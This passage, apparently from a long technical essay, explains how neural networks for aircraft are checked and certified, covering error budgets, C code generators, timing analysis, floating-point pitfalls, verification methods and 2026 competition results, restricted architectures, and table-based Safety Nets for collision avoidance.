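Valot and colleagues, most of whom work for Airbus Helicopters, tested the method on a network that estimates an aircraft's weight from 20 measurements over 16 time steps. On 4,288 test samples, the trained network's largest error was 0.55 on its output scale, against a limit of 1.0. The maximum-error requirement alone would therefore allow a discrepancy of about 0.45.

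Another requirement, on R², was much stricter. R² equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. The trained network scored 0.841 and had to stay at or above 0.83. From this, Valot and colleagues derived a limit of 0.008 on the discrepancy, then tried several number formats.

| Number format | Largest discrepancy found | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
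| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16 | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format popular in machine learning. It covers a very wide range of numbers but has only 8 bits of precision, compared with 11 in the standard 16-bit format. The 32-bit version gave the same largest discrepancy on an Intel server and on a PowerPC processor designed for embedded systems.

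The limit of 0.008 is too high for a worst case, because its formula uses the model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a model makes two errors, +1 and −1, and deployment changes them to +1.1 and −1.1. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula gives a maximum of 1.01. Replacing the signed average with the average size of the errors gives a safe limit of about 0.003. The 16-bit floating-point version would then be borderline, while the 32-bit version would still pass easily.

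The test samples also don't prove that the discrepancy stays within the limit on other inputs. For the 32-bit version, the largest discrepancy was thousands of times smaller than even the stricter limit, so a violation seems unlikely on similar inputs. Valot and colleagues leave a proof to future research and suggest that engineers might instead bound the probability of exceeding the limit.

### Code generators and their subsets

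A code generator turns a model file into a program, usually in C, that engineers can develop and check under the ordinary rules for airborne software. The weight estimator uses LSTM layers, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. None of the open-source generators that Valot and colleagues considered supported these layers, so the team had to rebuild the network by hand in Scade, a commercial tool for designing safety-critical software, and use Scade's own generator.

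A simpler network, which estimates loads on an aircraft, worked with two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE. The largest discrepancy was again 0.0000007. But the team first had to edit the ONNX file, because each generator accepted only its own subset of ONNX operators and settings. A common profile would let designers know before training which operators they could deploy.

Support for the full set of operators is improving. In February 2026, the software company emmtrix announced a generator that produces C code with no memory allocation at run time and with all control flow and memory layout fixed in advance (*New Open-Source Release*, 2026). A month later, emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reported that the generator passed about 98 percent of ONNX's official tests, roughly as many as ONNX's own reference implementation. Passing those tests does not settle questions that the specification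 leaves open.

### How long inference takes

Ravenscar's timing analysis requires a worst-case execution time for every task, which is unusually easy to find for neural network code. A fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs always performs 5,000 multiplications. Its loops have fixed lengths, and the code generator can reserve all the memory before the program starts. On a simple processor, a tool can therefore calculate the worst-case time from the number of passes through each loop and the slowest possible time for a pass.

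ACETONE generates code for this kind of analysis. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend it to multi-core processors in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They consider this a quicker route to deployment than GPUs and other accelerators, which aviation is not yet ready to use on board. Their method treats each layer as a task with a known worst-case execution time, adds the time to send data between cores, and computes a fixed schedule before generating the code.

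Suppose a network starts with a layer that takes 1 millisecond. Two branches follow, one taking 5 milliseconds and the other 4, and a final layer that takes 2 milliseconds combines them. Sending data between cores takes 1 millisecond.

| Arrangement | Start of the two branches | Start of the final layer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 1 and 6 ms | 10 ms | 12 ms |
| Two cores | 1 and 2 ms | 7 ms | 9 ms |
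| Two cores, both running the first layer | 1 and 1 ms | 6 ms | 8 ms |

Running the first layer twice saves time because the second core doesn't have to wait for its result. Finding the best timetable is difficult in general, but the method of Aït-Aïssa and colleagues can handle several hundred tasks, which is enough for the largest networks they expect if each layer is one task. Once a layer starts, no other task may interrupt it, so the result resembles a cyclic executive more than a set of Ravenscar tasks.

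The timetable is reliable only if the times used to build it are. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues assume that an added margin covers the delays that occur when cores compete for memory, but they do not study those delays. Khelassi and colleagues' measurements on the Raspberry Pi suggest that such a margin is hard to justify.

In *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor*, Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024) argue that modern accelerators lack predictable timing for much the same reason. They restrict the hardware instead. Each core has its own local memory, and a central core fetches data from shared memory on a timetable the compiler has calculated.

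GPUs are also hard to analyse because their software chooses among different ways of doing the same calculation. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) addresses part of this problem by extending NNEF, another model format, so that engineers can trace how a model has been divided up for parallel execution. The paper includes an implementation on an NVIDIA Xavier computer, but the method does not provide a worst-case execution time.

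Fixed graphs also exclude some newer kinds of model, such as mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each input. A safe time limit has to assume the slowest choice of parts, which may waste much of the time the design was meant to save. According to the DATE workshop programme, tools for embedded systems do not readily cover such conditional behaviour.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

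Most tools that prove properties of networks treat weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. In 32-bit floating point, however, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences. A network could behave well on a computer that adds numbers in one order and misclassify most inputs on a computer that adds them in another. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly, including those whose bounds were correct for exact arithmetic. An attacker would need to know a good deal about the onboard computer, but a company that buys a trained network from a supplier has reason to consider such an attack.

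Rounding can break a proved property without any attacker. In exact arithmetic, the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. It gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.9374999 for x of about 15.000003. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong about the deployed program.

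Verifying the C code is an obvious remedy, since its floating-point operations are explicit, but current tools seldom succeed. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verification tools on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11 percent of cases, a wrong answer in 3 percent, and no verdict in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Thales also had difficulty proving numerical code with SPARK. Most of the tools had improved greatly after an earlier version of the examples came out in 2023, so some of the difficulty may come from developers' limited experience with this kind of code.

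Restricting arithmetic might help more. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point numbers, which programs can store as integers and which have a known limit on rounding error. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. In the weight estimator tests, 16-bit integers kept the discrepancy to 0.0004, so this restriction need not reduce accuracy much. Engineers would have to prove that no overflow could occur, and SPARK is good at proving properties of this kind.

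### Stating which arithmetic a proof covers

VNN-LIB is a common language for putting questions to neural network verifiers. In version 1.0, users could not state which kind of numbers they meant, and different tools accepted incompatible versions of the language. Roy and colleagues set out version 2.0 in 2026 with exact rules for the form and meaning of every question. A simple one looks like this:

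```
(declare-network estimator
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.0))
```

This checks whether any input between 0 and 1 makes the output exceed 2. If a sound verifier shows that no such input exists, the output stays at or below 2 over the whole range. `float32` means that the answer must hold for 32-bit arithmetic. A user can write `real` instead, which lets the verifier use real numbers, but the answer may then be wrong for the deployed network. Existing tools can therefore keep working, but users have to accept that risk explicitly.

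Because ONNX has no formal semantics, Roy and colleagues define an interface, called a network theory, that lists what a model format must supply, including its number types, the meaning of its arithmetic and the function each model computes. They checked the definitions with the proof assistant Agda, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. ONNX itself still needs a network theory, and the SONNX group's definitions could provide much of it.

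Version 2.0 also lets an engineer ask one question about two networks that have the same structure but different weights or number types. For example, the engineer could ask whether any input within the operating range makes the outputs of a trained model and its compressed version differ by more than 0.003. If a verifier could answer that question for the arithmetic the networks actually use, a proof would replace the sampling in Valot and colleagues' method.

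George and colleagues instead write, run and verify networks inside the proof assistant Lean, using a framework called TorchLean. They use one definition of each network for both execution and proof, so they don't need to export it from one to the other. TorchLean models 32-bit arithmetic down to the individual bits, including the special values for infinity and invalid results.

External tools may search for a proof, but Lean checks the result. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, it certified 318 of 360 test images as safe against small changes to each pixel, taking a fraction of a millisecond per image. On 30 harder questions about larger digit-reading networks, the methods checked in Lean proved at most 6 safe, while an external tool whose results Lean had not checked reported 13.

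Exact arithmetic is also very slow in TorchLean. One step in developing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds with the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can run faster on a GPU, but only under the explicit assumption that the GPU's code matches the definition. For an aircraft, engineers could run the exact version on the ground as a reference and fly much faster code, but they would still need evidence that the two agree.

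### The trained network as a specification

In ordinary software, a Platinum-level proof takes a lot of work because engineers have to write a complete specification. For inference code, the model file produced by training can serve as that specification. If its semantics are precise, it determines the correct output for every input, and engineers can use the profile, the verified operators and the error budget to help prove or test the code against it.

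But code that meets this specification also reproduces the network's mistakes. If the trained sign reader misreads signs at dusk, a bit-exact copy will misread them the same way. In the weight estimator, the 32-bit version differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007 on the test samples, while the trained network was wrong by as much as 0.55. Nearly all of the error came from what the network had learned, so perfect execution would not have reduced it.

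## Restricting the network's architecture so that its behaviour can be proved

To rule out errors in what a network has learned, engineers have to restrict the network itself. They can often do this without losing much accuracy, because very different models can predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that developers can therefore choose, from several accurate models, one that meets other requirements, such as certifiability. SPARK's designers made a similar choice when they left out pointers, since programmers could write most control software without them.

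A network's form can affect how hard it is to verify, even when its outputs stay the same. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites networks to make them harder to verify in this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that used such networks to test verification tools. Restricting a network's architecture is meant to make verification easier.

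Engineers try to prove properties that are narrower than full correctness. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) considers it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define the task mathematically. An engineer can still require that small changes to a photograph do not change the network's answer, or that a robot's speed stays below a limit. A restriction on the architecture is useful if it makes such a property practical to prove or builds the property into the network.

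### Proving a property of two neurons

A very small network shows how the proofs work. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

To prove that y is never negative, an engineer can use interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation. It passes the whole range of each input through the network at once.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
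|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| y | −1 | 2 |

The lower bound for y is the lowest value of the first ReLU minus the highest value of the second, which is −1. This bound is sound, but too low to prove the property. For y to reach −1, x₁ + x₂ would have to be 0 while x₁ − x₂ was 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it calculates the range of each sum separately.

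Cutting the input range into smaller boxes tightens the bound but never brings it to zero, because the box in the corner where both inputs are near zero always leaves a small gap. With 10,000 boxes of side 0.01, the method proves only that y is at least −0.01.

A better method, called CROWN, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that it encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, and zero lies between them, then

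ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For z = x₁ − x₂, which runs from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The other ReLU never changes its input, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative. Therefore

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

This is halfway to a proof. To finish it, the engineer can consider two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU passes on its input, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
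- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

Every possible input falls into one of these cases, so y is never negative. Most leading verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, and if the bounds don't settle the question, they split the problem on one neuron or one input and calculate tighter bounds for each part. They repeat this until they have proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

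### How the cases multiply

A ReLU neuron is stable if its input cannot change sign over the range in question, and unstable if it can. In the example, the first neuron is stable and the second is unstable. Only unstable neurons need splitting into cases, but each one can double the number of cases. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers seldom have to check every case, because one split may stabilise other neurons or tighten the bounds enough to finish a whole branch. But unstable neurons also loosen the bounds. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that this looseness accumulates across layers and often leaves the final bounds too wide to prove anything. A deep network can therefore need more splits, even though each split helps less.

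Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one, or showing that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast method for all ReLU networks would also give fast solutions to many other problems that researchers believe have none.

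The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this neuron gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds:

ReLU(C − A − B)

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network must detect these. It can do so with the expression ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If all the expressions can be zero at once, the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that can determine this for every such network can therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

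This result is about the worst case, and Vidal and Ferry stress that an NP-hard problem can still be manageable in practice. They report that general-purpose optimisation software has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encoded random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. NP-completeness therefore does not rule out finding a class of useful networks on which proofs usually succeed.

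### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues also built a verifier, *Reluplex* (2017), and tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may violate the ReLU equations, fixes the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when the fixes keep failing.

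ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for turning gently or sharply to the left or right, or for giving no warning, and the system selects the option with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, one of which requires that "no warning" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

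In the version that researchers now use as a benchmark, four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check, many of them in under three seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

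The counterexamples are also useful because each gives engineers exact readings to investigate. But the properties could be written only because the inputs are a few physical quantities, so "straight ahead" can be defined as a range of angles. For a network that detects aircraft from camera images, someone would have to define which of all possible images show an aircraft straight ahead.

### Architectures with properties built in

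ACAS Xu's designers did not choose its architecture to make proofs easy. Other researchers have restricted models for that purpose.

| Model | Restriction | Property gained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | No negative weights | Raising an input never lowers the output | Cannot learn an effect that reverses |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | A limit on how much each layer can enlarge a change | Small changes cannot alter a clear answer | Harder to tell similar inputs apart |
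| Decision tree | A series of tests, usually on one input each | A program can list and check every rule | Low accuracy on images |
| Binarised network | Weights and signals of only −1 or +1 | The network becomes a logical formula | Loss of fine distinctions |
| Logic-gate network | Simple logic gates instead of neurons | The network becomes a smaller logical formula | Little on small tables of data, but proofs slow down as accuracy rises |

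Monotonicity is the easiest of these properties to guarantee. If no weight is negative, increasing an input cannot lower any sum in the first layer, and applying ReLU preserves order. The same is true of every later layer, so the network's output cannot decrease. A tool can check the restriction by looking at the sign of each weight, much as a compiler checks the Ravenscar restrictions, and the guarantee then covers all inputs.

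The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate how much life remains in an aircraft component. One of the company's requirements is that the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain measurements change. The networks are not monotone by design, so verifiers have to check this requirement separately around each chosen data point. Seven tools settled all 62 of Collins's questions, which also covered robustness and expected ranges, and found violations in 17.

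How much monotonicity limits a network depends on the task. A monotone network cannot learn that an engine wears fastest at both very low and very high temperatures. A ReLU network without negative weights also cannot learn an effect that levels off, because the slope of its output never decreases as an input rises. Designers can remove this second limit by letting some units take the minimum of their inputs and others the maximum.

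A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast an output can change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the outputs differ by at most L × d. Suppose every score in a sign reader has this limit, and the leading score is ahead of the next by m. Each score can move by at most L × d, so no change smaller than

m / (2L)

can alter the reading. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the reading is safe against any change smaller than 0.25. This takes one run of the network and one division, with no search.

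Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the simplest way to bound it is to multiply the bounds for the layers. If each of ten layers can triple a change, the bound is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the safe distance too small to be useful. Designers therefore keep each layer's bound to about 1. This makes it harder for the network to separate inputs that look alike. If two images of different signs are 0.4 apart, they cannot both have a safe distance above 0.2, however well the network has learned.

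A decision tree applies tests such as "is the distance below 500 metres?" until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A tree with 1,000 leaves divides the possible inputs into 1,000 boxes, and a program can verify a property by checking each one. Each path to a leaf is a rule that an engineer can read and compare with a requirement, so trees restore some of the traceability that neural networks lack.

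A single tree works poorly on images because one pixel carries little information about what a picture shows. Trees do much better on tables of data. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that large groups of trees still outperformed neural networks on typical medium-sized tables. But these groups are harder to verify than a single tree, because their leaves can combine in an enormous number of ways.

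Binarised networks have had mixed results. The 2026 competition included three that recognise traffic signs, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. Two of them kept a few non-binary values and read over 95 percent of German signs correctly. The third was entirely binary and read 81.5 percent, although it also used smaller images, which may explain part of the difference. The tools had to determine in 45 cases whether slight changes to the pixels could alter the reading. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 and left 9 undecided, and no tool proved robustness in any of the cases.

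Restricting the weights therefore did not make these networks robust, and it may have made them harder for general verifiers to analyse. A binarised unit's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its input crosses zero. If a verifier cannot determine the sign of that input, it must allow for both outputs, even if the input barely varies. Logic-based tools are a more natural match for such networks.

### Training for proof

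Developers can also keep an ordinary architecture and train it to be easier to verify. In certified training, the optimiser calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each example and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained this way. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a change of 2/255 is about two brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

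| Images | Largest change to each value | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so engineers who wanted these proofs would lose a lot of accuracy, about 12 percentage points. In return, they would get a guarantee against changes that most people would not notice, and it would cover only two-thirds of the images.

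A wider version of the first network was correct more often, at 85.4 percent, but the verifier could prove it robust on only 60.3 percent of the images. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower network. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, the wider network would have been proved robust on 74.6 percent of the images and the narrower one on 72.6 percent. The wider network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify. A developer who needs a certificate would still have reason to choose the narrower one.

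### Logic-gate networks

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a more radical restriction. Each unit in the network is one of the 16 possible logic gates with two true-or-false inputs, such as "A and B" or "A or B but not both". The connections between units are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, so an optimiser can adjust it gradually. Afterwards, the developer keeps only one gate per unit.

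The last layer has a block of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most gates on. Its confidence is that block's share of all the output gates that are on. For example, if 90 gates are on for one class and 30 for the other, the confidence is 90/120, or 0.75.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 gates, and trained each design from five random starts. They used five tables of data about people.

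| Data | People | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 |
| Adult, with five income bands | 195,665 | 7 | 5 |

Logic gates need true-or-false inputs, so the researchers divided the range of each numeric feature, such as age, into at most 20 steps, or 5 for the German Credit dataset.

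The properties they checked are global, which means that they cover all possible inputs and not only those near a chosen example. For a confidence threshold κ, the requirement is:

Any two similar inputs x and x′ get the same class if the confidence for x is above κ.

For global fairness, two people are similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. For global robustness, two inputs are similar if their numerical features differ by at most a few steps and their other features are the same. To check a property, the researchers encoded two copies of the network as one logical formula, with conditions that the inputs are similar, the first copy's confidence is above κ and the predicted classes differ. They gave the formula to Kissat, a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. If Kissat shows that no such values exist, the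 network has the property. The researchers repeated the search with different values of κ to find the lowest one for which the property held, to within 0.05.

Each fairness search on gender or ethnicity had an eight-hour limit, and Kissat finished within it for every network on four of the five datasets. On German Credit, it finished for networks with up to 100 gates per layer, but in the gender searches it finished for only one network with 150 gates per layer and none of the larger ones. German Credit was the smallest dataset but had the most features. Kresse and colleagues suspect that the size of the input encoding, particularly the number of numerical features, affects the search time.

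The restricted networks lost little accuracy on these tasks. Even the smallest were about as accurate as conventional networks from an earlier verification study, or better, except on COMPAS, which needed more than 100 gates per layer. As the networks grew, however, there was a trade-off between accuracy and ease of proof. On the Adult data, enlarging the output layer to 300 gates gave 83.4 percent accuracy, compared with 82.6 percent for enlarging the earlier layers instead. But a larger output layer also made verification much slower, while larger earlier layers had little effect on its speed.

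The guarantees are also weaker than the word "global" suggests, because they do not apply to answers below the confidence threshold. On the Adult data, the robustness guarantees that let numbers move by four or five steps apply to no answers at all, because no input reached the required confidence. For fairness, the researchers confirmed that at least one input reached each threshold, but this does not show how many real people the guarantee would cover.

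These networks have at most 900 gates, and every feature has a clear meaning. Earlier researchers trained logic-gate networks on small images, but Kresse and colleagues leave global proofs for complex image tasks to future work. Their results support using such networks for small decisions based on a few measurements, which embedded systems often make.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, and its main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, extends CROWN with branch and bound and runs thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It settled 94 percent of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92 percent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

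The next table shows the winner's results on networks of very different sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within safe limits from any state the certificate accepts | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice to aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 never changes the class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
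| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to all pixels never change the class | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image never change the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but the tool proved all 18 of its properties. Each proof covers one photograph and its near copies, and some of the properties allow only a few pixels to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The controller networks are tiny, but their properties cover every state in a bounded range. A verifier can search the whole range because these networks have only two to six inputs.

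Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify than other networks of the same size. Their attention layers compare parts of the input with one another and multiply the results, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain quantities instead of a ReLU. The competition's transformers were much simpler than usual, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 percent on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest questions, so the tools would probably do better on a random sample.

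Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result may be a real advance, but a faulty tool that declared everything safe could have scored as well, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Errors of this kind matter more in aviation than in a contest, since DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. The winner made one error in the main track, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Some of the errors were faulty counterexamples, which an engineer could detect by running the network, but a false proof is harder to notice. Most of the tools also reason about real numbers, so their proofs may not hold exactly on a computer, which rounds them.

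One remedy is to make each verifier produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In the first case of the two-neuron example, a counterexample would need 2x₂ < 0. The input range gives x₂ ≥ 0, and multiplying by 2 gives 2x₂ ≥ 0, a contradiction. The number 2 is the certificate, and anyone can check it by repeating the multiplication. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how to combine longer lists of such numbers from all the branches into one proof, but does not test the method on real networks. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require certificates from every tool.

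Larger computers will help only up to a point. Standard versions of CROWN need a network's weights and their own tables of coefficients to fit in the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both between two processors, which halved the memory each one needed but forced the tool to use interval bounds in some places. On a six-layer network, the bounds changed by more than 700. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by less than 40 percent, and neither method reduces the number of cases.

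Reusing work from one proof in the next has also brought limited gains. Das and colleagues developed a method for choosing when to reuse work, which made verification 1.13 times as fast on average as an existing reuse method.

### Language models

For text, researchers usually ask whether a model's answer stays the same when the words change slightly. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) defines a model as robust if its behaviour stays the same however the embeddings move within a small radius. If the embeddings of a word's synonyms lie inside that radius, a proof of robustness covers all those synonyms.

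So far, proofs about general-purpose language models cover only parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In the second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, the paper's method certified 47.9 percent of the 480 cases tested, while the CROWN verification method certified 0.2 percent.

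Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also worked one layer at a time, on GPT-2 and some newer small models. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler network to imitate part of it, and Ladner and Althoff wanted to prove that the imitation was close. For a region of possible inputs to a layer, they calculated a bound, δ, on the difference between the imitation's output and the original's. For one type of imitation in GPT-2, δ was below 1 in an early layer. The discrepancies grew in later layers, until the imitations were arguably too inaccurate to interpret. Training the imitation with verification in mind reduced δ by about 90 percent in the layer they tested.

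These proofs concern the imitation and do not limit what GPT-2 writes. They also do not combine into a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built a separate input region for each layer because verifiers cannot yet propagate one region through all the layers. A better verifier would not be enough to prove robustness, because GPT-2 is often not robust. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

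The leading language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the small GPT-2 and more than 10 million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Size alone does not determine how hard a proof will be, as VGG16 shows, but these models also pass long texts through many layers of attention, which verifiers handle worst.

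Engineers can instead verify a small network that works alongside a language model. The competition included two such networks, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point in a 30-dimensional space. The property requires the small network to give the right class for every point in a box that contains the sentence and a set of paraphrases.

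The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions. They proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Each proof covered every point in the box, but a new paraphrase could still fall outside the box. The proofs did not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

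## Surrounding the network with a component that can be checked

Engineers can seldom prove what a large network will do, but an aircraft may still be safe if a simpler component can override the network. They then have to verify that component and its connection to the network. In a Safety Net, the component stores the right answers for inputs that the network gets wrong. In runtime assurance, it monitors the aircraft and switches to a backup controller before the network can cause an accident.

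### Collision avoidance by table

Researchers developed Safety Nets for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, is now replacing an older system on airliners, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

These systems look up their advice in tables. To make a table, designers model encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They set penalties for collisions and for unnecessary alerts, and a program calculates the expected penalty of every advisory in every state. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues point out that preventing collisions conflicts with avoiding unnecessary alerts, so the result is a compromise. In flight, the computer finds the entry for the current encounter and issues the advisory with the lowest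 expected penalty.

ACAS Xu has five tables for horizontal manoeuvres, one for each previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. That is too much for most aircraft computers. *Policy Compression* (Kyle Julian and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network could imitate a table in about a thousandth of the memory. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex came from this line of work.

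Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states that needed no warning, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those that needed a turn, where accuracy matters most. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes simulated encounters in which aircraft following the networks' advice collided, even with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

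### Building a Safety Net

Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed the remedy in 2021 in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published the first open-source version. They worked with HCAS and VCAS, two simplified systems that give horizontal and vertical advice. The construction has five steps:

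1. Engineers take the decision table as the specification. It gives the right advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters.
2. They train networks on all the grid points. They hold none back for testing, because the networks only have to memorise a finite table.
3. They run the trained networks on every grid point and compare each answer with the table.
4. They store every point that a network got wrong, together with the right advisory.
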